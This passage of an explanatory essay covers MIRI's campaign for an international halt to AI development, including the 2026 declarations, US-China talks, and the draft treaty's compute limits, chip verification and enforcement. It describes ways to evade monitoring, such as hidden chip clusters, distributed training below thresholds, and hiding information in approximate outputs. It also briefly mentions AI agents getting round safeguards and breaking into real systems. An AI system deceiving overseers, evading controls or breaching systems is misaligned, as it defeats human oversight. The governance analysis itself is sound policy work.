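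A halt can begin before any of this is settled. Someone can support a halt and expect ordinary researchers, perhaps with the help of AI mathematicians, to do the work. But the answers affect how long governments would be committing themselves, and it is harder to persuade them to sign a treaty that might last a century than one that might last fifteen years. One participant suggested a political condition instead, with the halt ending once there was a global consensus to proceed and people had democratically accepted the remaining risk.

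### What changed MIRI's mind in 2023

Until 2023, MIRI thought the obstacles to an international agreement were so obvious that it placed more hope in a technical solution, even though researchers had made little progress. The release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then lowered its hopes for research. Both models were more capable than some staff had expected, which suggested that companies might need few or no further discoveries to build something that could destroy the world. At the same time, the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected.

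Yudkowsky's TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and Stewart wrote that it prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Bourgon was pleasantly surprised by how sensibly people outside the field reacted.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it. MIRI (2024) was especially pleased with the statement because it focused on extinction and any policymaker could understand it.

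In December, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues from both parties invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to such a scenario, while senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that at the start of the year, MIRI would not have predicted this much interest.

These events are good evidence that politicians had become willing to discuss extinction, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to a halt, and MIRI spoke only of a glimmer of hope. People who read an article may disagree with it. The one-sentence statement included no call for a halt, and the company leaders who signed it went on building more capable AI.

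### What the argument claims

Bourgon thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but still the best plan MIRI knew of. Critics therefore can't refute him just by showing that governments are unlikely to agree to a halt. They would have to show that another plan has better odds, or that campaigning for a halt makes matters worse.

Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving without a halt, which is about the most MIRI's leaders allow, and a 50% chance with one. A campaign that raises the probability of a halt from 4% to 5% then adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of survival:

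0.01 × (50% − 10%) = 0.4 percentage points

Alignment research would be an equally good use of the same effort if it raised the chance of surviving without a halt by about 0.4 percentage points. If the campaign lowered that chance by the same amount, for example by driving researchers away, it would achieve nothing overall. So a very small chance of success can justify a campaign, but only if the campaign changes what governments are likely to do and its side effects are also small.

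### From public alarm to policy

Governments responded to the alarm of 2023. President Biden issued an executive order that required reports on some large models, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and the European Union passed its AI Act. None of this stopped companies from building more capable systems. The summit also showed how hard it is to hold anyone to a vague promise. In 2024, MIRI wrote that some leading companies seemed not to be honouring voluntary agreements made there, but it later added a correction because it was no longer sure that they had made any specific commitments.

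Alarm was much greater in 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called on the United States to coordinate with China to slow AI development, and MIRI counted over a thousand AI company employees among those calling for a possible slowdown. If alarm were enough to bring about a halt, governments should at least have begun to propose one.

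The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September as the UN General Assembly opened, carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

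That last request is the closest any of them came to MIRI's off switch, since it would give governments a place to meet and an agreed time to consider stopping. But the institution wouldn't necessarily have the power to shut anything down, and the leaders only asked others to explore the idea. The United States and China were not among the signatories.

The day after the leaders' call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. According to Aguirre, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. This proposal had a deadline, but a framework for managing risks could allow development to continue indefinitely.

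Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Their *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) promises a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control. Companies are to follow safety standards overseen by national authorities. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies had also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the agreement was too weak.

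A shutdown mechanism inside a company differs from MIRI's off switch because the company decides when to use it. The list of signatories is a bigger weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, the government with the most power over them, did not. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The signatories also began by affirming a shared interest in building advanced AI and making it widely available, which is hard to reconcile with halting its development.

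Public alarm has therefore moved policy, mostly towards testing and reporting. Governments that had only begun to discuss extinction in 2023 were signing declarations about loss of control and verification three years later. This is progress towards the off switch, but none of these declarations included MIRI's main goal, an international halt to AI development.

### Whether rival states would join

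MIRI argues that the United States and China have nothing to win by racing to build superintelligence, because it would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. This is its reply to the many people who think a race is unavoidable because each country would fear that the other was using a halt to get ahead.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that one government could build superintelligence while its rival holds back, and that the chance of this killing everyone is *p*. Call the value of winning *W* and the loss if everyone dies *L*. The government does better by holding back as well if

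*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If a government considers extinction ten times as bad as winning would be good, it should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If *p* is above 90%, as MIRI's leaders believe, it should hold back even if it wants to win nine times as much as it wants to survive. But this is true only while the rival also holds back, because one government's restraint leaves most of the danger in place if the other goes ahead. Two governments could therefore both want a halt and still race because neither trusts the other. A halt requires leaders who believe the danger is high and who can check what the other side is doing.

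MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026, updated in October) collects evidence about Chinese leaders' beliefs. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control and for a global framework based on consensus. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. In September 2026 the body that sets China's AI standards warned that AI might improve itself faster than humans could control it, and listed deception and disobedience among the risks.

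In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and the article did not call for slowing down.

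The officials in MIRI's memo did not call for that either. MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, and left out China's reaction in September, when American companies proposed a slowdown. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that China's minister of state security had published an essay that same weekend on six main risks of AI, including one to the security of the political regime. Chinese officials evidently see no contradiction in warning about AI and refusing to slow it down.

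An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, dismissed such statements as public relations and argued that China's rules on AI did not show that it was willing to sign a treaty limiting AI. The argument about the rules still holds. Calling the statements public relations now seems too dismissive, because a standards body and a Party journal mainly address people inside China, and their warnings have become quite specific.

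Beijing's refusal in September was also a response to a particular offer. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to restrict Chinese access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the angry response, and an analyst quoted in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see this as a plan to slow China down more than the United States, so their refusal is weak evidence of how they would respond to a halt that bound both countries equally.

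The American government has been at least as reluctant. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Less than two weeks later he and Xi agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

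The White House's name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, and the Chinese announcement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers only to an AI dialogue. Nothing in either announcement is about stopping superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The only detail came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden to keep AI from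 controlling nuclear weapons.

A rule about military decisions is much easier to accept than a halt because neither country has to give up its place in the race. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and he argued that American companies had to keep their lead. His government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week.

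Specialists expect little from the talks in the near future. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told ThePrint that results would probably be limited but that a channel for sharing information was an important start. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

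Both governments began talking and agreed on something within a few months, so the record doesn't show that a race is unavoidable. However, neither has publicly accepted that superintelligence would probably kill whoever built it, the belief that would make a halt attractive to both. The companies may be no closer to accepting it. jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect human-level AI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously, though he thought this could change quickly.

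### Whether it would take a disaster

Governments might agree to a halt only after AI has killed many people. MIRI allowed for this in 2024, when it argued that early policy work could set precedents for governments to build on if a major but survivable disaster alarmed them.

Events in 2026 suggest that talks can start without a disaster. In May, before Trump's visit to Beijing, American officials discussed reviving talks with China on an emergency channel. Trump's administration had shown little interest in such a dialogue when it took office, but according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), alarm in both capitals at Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, changed officials' minds. The leaders who signed the September call also pointed to recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards and breaking into real systems.

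The steps that followed were small, and a larger shock would not necessarily produce larger ones. Bessent cited cyberattacks carried out with Chinese models as a reason for American companies to stay ahead. A government that suffers an attack by AI may decide that it needs better AI of its own, especially if it blames a rival.

Waiting is also dangerous if MIRI is right, because the first real disaster might be one that nobody survives. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) similarly urged governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot. The off switch is a sensible response. A frightened government may have only days to act, and it could do far more in that time if the laws, the technical means and the contacts with other governments already existed. For that reason, someone who thinks a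 halt is unlikely, or even undesirable today, could support building the off switch.

### Whether a failed attempt does harm

In its comparison, MIRI also assumes that a failed campaign would leave the world no worse off. The commenter who predicted that MIRI's new strategy would put people off technical research thought the strategy would probably do more harm than good.

A badly presented proposal could also make a later agreement harder to reach. ChinaTechNews reported that many people in China saw the September calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead. If they come to associate any halt with American chip controls, they may distrust even a fair offer. This risk depends mainly on who makes the proposal and what else they ask for. MIRI wants a halt that binds American companies too, which should make its proposal easier to defend in Beijing than Amodei's.

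Another danger is that only the more cautious countries would stop. One commenter on the strategy update wanted the United States, the European Union, Canada, Taiwan and Japan to adopt MIRI's guidelines, and left out China. Unless those countries could also prevent others from building superintelligence, a less careful developer might take the lead. MIRI avoids this problem by asking for a worldwide agreement, but the worldwide scope also makes the agreement hard to get.

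Weak agreements might also do harm if governments used them to reassure the public that they had dealt with the danger. But a halt would need many of the same things, such as shared evaluations, incident reports and officials who know their counterparts abroad. A month after the Paris Call was signed, it was too early to tell whether it would help MIRI's cause or reduce the pressure on governments.

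How much these harms matter depends on how likely humanity is to survive without a halt. MIRI's leaders put that chance below 10%, so they think there is little to lose. Someone who puts it at 75%, and at 85% with a halt, would expect the campaign in the earlier example to raise the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, a quarter of the gain MIRI would expect, so a much smaller harm would cancel it out. People who disagree about whether to campaign for a halt may therefore agree about how governments behave and disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

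## What an international halt would require in practice

MIRI's Technical Governance Team studies how governments could restrict or stop AI development. Lisa Thiergart founded it in February 2024, according to her MIRI staff page, four months before the agent foundations team left. The team's main proposal is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, published with a long commentary as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

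They concede that no government is ready to sign such an agreement, and they describe their numbers as guesses. They believe the agreement would be technically enough to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into force at once, though advances in AI could weaken it.

### The work that led to the agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) compares several methods states could use for each of three goals: tracking AI chips, confirming that nobody is carrying out a large training run, and certifying tests of what a model can do. The simplest way to track chips, according to MIRI's 2026 summary of the paper, is to send international inspectors to data centres to count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras.

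Scher and Thiergart used the amount of computation in an AI system's training as a proxy for its danger. An ideal rule might let developers proceed only after showing an international body that their system was safe, but Scher and Thiergart thought researchers understood AI safety too poorly for states to discuss such a rule usefully.

The team's 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four courses governments might take. They could leave AI companies mostly alone, as they did then. The United States could race to build advanced AI itself and use it to control everyone else's development. Rival states could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Or governments could build an off switch and later use it to halt development together. MIRI wrote that only the halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe, a judgment that depends heavily on its view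 of alignment.

### Who would join first

The United States and China would start the coalition and make up its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else continued, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two would therefore have to agree first and then bring in the rest of the world.

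A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Either Council member could veto the body's decisions, and the Council would act only by consensus. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard to include in a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

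The consensus rule protects the United States and China from each other, but it also weakens inspections. A member that suspected a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so either power could block inspections on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries use their intelligence services to do their own verification, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned.

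### Limits on training

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Developers who wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report the run beforehand, show inspectors the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They could use only methods on an approved list.
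- Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.
- Developers could train existing models further, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP.

People could keep using existing models. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

MIRI's main limit on training, 10^24 FLOP, is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for stricter rules at ten times MIRI's limit, and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at a hundred times MIRI's limit. In late 2025, a training run at MIRI's limit cost around a million dollars.

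MIRI's team would prefer to limit what AI models can do, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late. The team's example international agreement therefore limits the computation used in training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computation it would take to build superintelligence, so the team set the limit well below what was used to train the strongest models of the time. MIRI calls even this limit a gamble.

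### Finding the chips and watching what they do

Under the draft, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could visit. Members would have 120 days to move these clusters and to register the location, type and number of their chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Smaller clusters might have to move into large data centres, which would stay where they were.

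Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory. Few companies can make them, which would simplify the task. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. China is developing a supply chain of its own, which inspectors would have to cover too.

Inspectors would need to know what chips are used for as well as where they are, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables. They could also measure a data centre's power use, or rerun some of its computations to check that the operator had described them truthfully.

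Three of the six papers that the team presented at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 are about this problem, according to MIRI's *Summary: TGT's 2026 ICML Papers*:

- Rahman and Tajdari built a program that detects training from a chip's memory use, power consumption and similar measurements, without reading the data on the chip.
- Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that taps every cable into and out of a data centre and stores a fingerprint of the traffic elsewhere. Auditors can later ask the operator to send the same data again and check that the fingerprints match, without ever seeing the data.
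- Cankaya also showed that auditors who know how a developer has set up its hardware and software can reproduce a model's output exactly. If they had to accept an approximate match, an operator could hide information in the small differences. This paper won the workshop's best paper award.

These results make verification more plausible, but governments would still have to turn them into equipment that both sides trusted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that a capable state couldn't secretly defeat. Until then, governments would rely on on-site inspectors, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

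### What sixteen chips could do

Sixteen H100s are the largest cluster that anyone could keep unregistered. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI. If a training run uses 40% of that capacity, the cluster performs

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

At this speed it needs about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

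A determined developer could finish sooner by using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. Scher and colleagues estimate that this approach would take two years at 50% use. They give similar figures for larger clusters, along with the dates by which they expect governments to have found and registered those clusters.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
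|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

A hidden cluster of 16 chips is therefore a small danger with 2025 methods, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 could exceed the limit in under two weeks. The table also shows that governments would find clusters of each size at about the time those clusters could finish their first forbidden run. The last row doesn't match the treaty's text, which gives members 120 days to register everything. MIRI admits that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

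Better algorithms would quickly change these figures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If so, 16 H100s that need two years to train a model could train an equally capable one in eight months with methods a year newer, and in 27 days with methods three years newer. Regulators could lower the limits to keep up, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary home computers. To avoid this, the team wants to restrict research as well as chips.

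### Limits on research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on methods for training outside monitored facilities, better AI chips and better ways of making them. Members could not fund, teach or publish research on the prohibited list. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on these subjects, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in former AI companies.

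Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to avoid it. Controls on chips alone would not be enough. Scher (2025), writing for MIRI, cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI algorithms needed less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Researchers could have made those advances on hardware that nobody would monitor.

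He is more hopeful about monitoring researchers. The leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and he guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present speed. That might be enough for a short halt. Over nine years, however, a threefold improvement every three years would multiply to 27-fold, which again reduces the two-year run on 16 H100s to 27 days. A halt lasting decades would need to stop nearly all of this research.

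Scher acknowledged that the team also had no good definition of restricted research when it published the draft. His 2026 workshop paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines more than twenty ways to check compliance but does not recommend specific restrictions. He found that protecting whistleblowers would be the easiest to introduce, because it needs no new technology. To protect privacy, software could review researchers' code and alert a person only when it found something suspicious. But inspectors cannot apply these methods until somebody decides which research to restrict.

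Under the draft, officials would have to decide which alignment research could go ahead. This decision would be especially awkward because such research might also help someone make AI more capable, as Soares feared when he defended MIRI's secrecy in 2018. If officials were too cautious, they could waste much of the time the halt had gained.

Restricting what people may study and publish also raises a civil liberties problem. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case.

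Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and computers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because as few as one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence, and they might have power that nobody could challenge. This is a serious reply for readers who expect alignment to succeed, but it matters less to those who share MIRI's expectation that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its owners. Those readers have to weigh the loss of freedom directly against the risk of extinction.

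### States that stay out, and changes to the rules

Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment from its members. Members could also impose sanctions on these countries, ban imports of their AI services, and arrest researchers who moved abroad to do forbidden work. Countries that joined could keep and use AI chips under supervision, and poorer ones could get help with the costs. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all took part, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced chips, and the chips already in countries outside the agreement would gradually wear out.

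This plan includes no alternative if the United States and China refuse to lead. A proposal by eva b, posted on LessWrong, starts with middle powers instead. They would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside their group to press those countries, including the superpowers, to accept rules like MIRI's. It is less clear whether they could put much pressure on countries that most of them depend on for trade and technology.

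The director of the technical body could change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could amend the treaty by consensus, while other members could only suggest changes. Every three years, the Council would hold a conference to review how the treaty was working. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of successes and experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked.

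A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues don't claim much expertise on these terms and expect governments to negotiate over them at length. The terms would be hardest to enforce against the two founding countries. The team mentions one remedy, switches that would let each founding country permanently shut down the other's chips, but left it out of the draft.

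### Whether falling costs defeat the limits

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability may be falling much faster than the draft assumes. In December 2025 the team published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, 16 H100s could do a two-year training job in 12 days with methods only a year newer. Both this rate and the draft's are for a field in which thousands of people work freely and publish much of what they find, so progress should be slower under a halt. But progress made before the agreement takes effect would also reduce the compute needed. When MIRI set the limits in November 2025, it imagined governments would bring them into force within one to two years.

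A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds suspected that superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter concluded that any plan should avoid depending on one. The objection is hard to refute because nobody knows the true figure, and it applies to every plan that relies on controlling computers. If the commenter is right, a halt could succeed only by preventing people from discovering the necessary ideas.

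The draft also depends on existing models being safe to keep. In August 2025 the team thought these models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That judgement is out of date, because AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people used existing models as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive controls and might be impossible.

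*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues more generally that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and companies release dangerous models, and that they might not notice when they had lost it. It recommends that governments start now with cheap measures such as tracking chips, improving verification technology and sharing information between the United States and China. This weakens the team's original claim, because a treaty that would have been sufficient in 2025 may not be sufficient by the time anyone signs it.

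### Whether someone could hide enough chips

Scher expects governments to find most existing chips and nearly all new ones. He guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape detection. A group that ran 10,000 H100s together for a year could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, 300 times the limit. The missing chips would more likely belong to many owners, and a cluster of that size would be hard to hide because it uses several megawatts of power. But a government that wanted a secret programme could collect the chips over time. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls.

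An evader could also spread the work over many small sites, each below the threshold for registration. Each site would train on a different part of the data, and the sites would combine their results over the internet. The draft forbids this, but a government that found one site might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger network.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used published experimental results to simulate distributed training networks and found that they could produce models as capable as the best then available. Exceeding MIRI's limit would take less than $2 million worth of unmonitored hardware, compared with $31 million for the EU threshold and $3.8 billion for the Californian one.

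In response, the team changed its draft, which had originally let a site have any amount of memory as long as its computing power stayed below that of 16 H100s. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. The limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and forces an evader to use five times as many sites. MIRI argues that a network of tens of thousands of sites would be almost impossible to keep secret, since any technician who visited them could report it.

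That is convincing for the largest models but not for runs just above MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost $500,000, so $2 million buys only about four sites, which a handful of trusted people could look after. The limit is therefore much easier to break than a higher one would be. MIRI can reply that it set the limit low to leave a wide margin, so a violation on this scale would probably not produce anything dangerous, but that margin shrinks each time algorithms improve.

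Outside assessments differ on how long chip monitoring will remain practical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could probably verify rules about AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher was one of the report's many authors, so its support is not fully independent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It also cites Mueller, who is more sceptical and argues that governing AI would require total government control over the world's computers, because AI runs on ordinary distributed computing.

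Mueller's argument is too strong today, because the most capable models still need large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. It would be much more persuasive if training moved to ordinary hardware.

Criminals, as well as governments, might try to evade a halt. One reader asked Scher how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel, with its money and smuggling experience, from buying up unused chips and hiring unemployed AI researchers. Scher answered that few chips would sit unused because they would remain valuable for legal uses. He also said governments would crack down on smuggling and recruitment, as they do with weapons of mass destruction. Few people know how to build the most advanced AI, and he expected social pressure to keep most of them from working for a cartel.

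### Whether enforcement could start a war

The draft would let any member act against a country or group that was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member would first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the danger was over. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions. Scher used the phrase "verification at gunpoint" to describe the resulting pressure on countries to prove their innocence.

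The promise not to retaliate binds only members, and a country that had refused to join would be one of the most likely targets. The attacker would also judge the evidence for itself, and the Council would review the attack only afterwards. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Governments can be badly wrong about secret weapons programmes, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist.

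Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these examples give little idea of what would happen if the United States found a secret AI project in China, or China found one in the United States.

The team answers that states would attack in self-defence whether or not a treaty mentioned it. With clear rules, everyone would know what would provoke an attack, which should deter violations and make attacks rarer. This argument is reasonable if all the major powers believe that superintelligence would kill them. If only some do, one country may see a deadly threat in a data centre that another considers an ordinary research project, and the clause could help to justify a war. Many people who accept that AI poses a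 substantial risk may still reject the proposal because of this danger.

### How far arms control is a fair comparison

Almost every part of the draft has some precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what countries already had, and the signatories scrapped dozens of warships. In the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues cite these cases as evidence that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures would stop superintelligence.

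A halt would also have to meet a much higher standard than nuclear arms treaties have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. In MIRI's view, a single failure of an AI treaty could kill everyone. START I left the United States and the Soviet Union with up to 6,000 deployed warheads each, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. A halt would require rival powers to give up the technology they were competing to build.

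In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that AI is in one way easier to control than nuclear weapons, because a country may gain from secretly building the weapons but not from building a misaligned superintelligence. Governments that don't believe this would still have a motive to cheat.

Arms control has usually grown in small steps, and the team has become more open to this approach. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025, advised against taking smaller steps first on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. Two months later, Scher and colleagues described a possible six-stage path that would begin with joint declarations and shared information, with binding limits on training coming into force in the fourth stage. The incident-reporting channel that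 Trump and Xi set up in September 2026 resembles a second-stage measure.

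## How MIRI campaigns for a halt and what effect can be shown

Leaders will sign a treaty like MIRI's only if they believe that superintelligence would be deadly, and since 2024 MIRI has put much of its effort into persuading them. It budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach in 2026, more than for research. It has produced a lot of material, and many people have seen it. There is little evidence that this changed anyone's opinion, and no clear case in which it changed a government's policy.

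### The strategy of May 2024

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, by MIRI's communications manager Gretta Duleba (2024), set out the plan for the campaign. The objective was "Shut it down", meaning that MIRI would try to convince the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Until they agreed, it would ask governments and companies to build an off switch.

Legislators usually reach agreement by compromising, and MIRI feared that they would bargain away the provisions that made a law strong enough. It thought they would hold out for such a law only if they really understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable, rather than shift it.

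She described four audiences:

- Policymakers and their staff were the main audience because they can pass the laws MIRI wants.
- Policymakers' advisers mattered because some policymakers can't judge the argument themselves. MIRI had most hope of advisers who think carefully about risk, particularly those with experience in national security.
- The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters.
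- Technical readers were already MIRI's strongest advocates. Duleba also wanted them to hold MIRI to a high standard, which she thought only they could do.

MIRI did not expect to persuade most recognised AI experts and did not think it needed to. This is a weak point in the plan, because a senator who can't judge the argument will probably ask one of those experts.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to save MIRI's credibility for requests that might succeed. She decided that MIRI would say what it believed. Many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so nobody was making the full case openly. She also thought that audiences notice when somebody is managing them, and that a softened message would never persuade a government to do something as drastic as a halt. MIRI accepted that it might lose some invitations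 in the short term.

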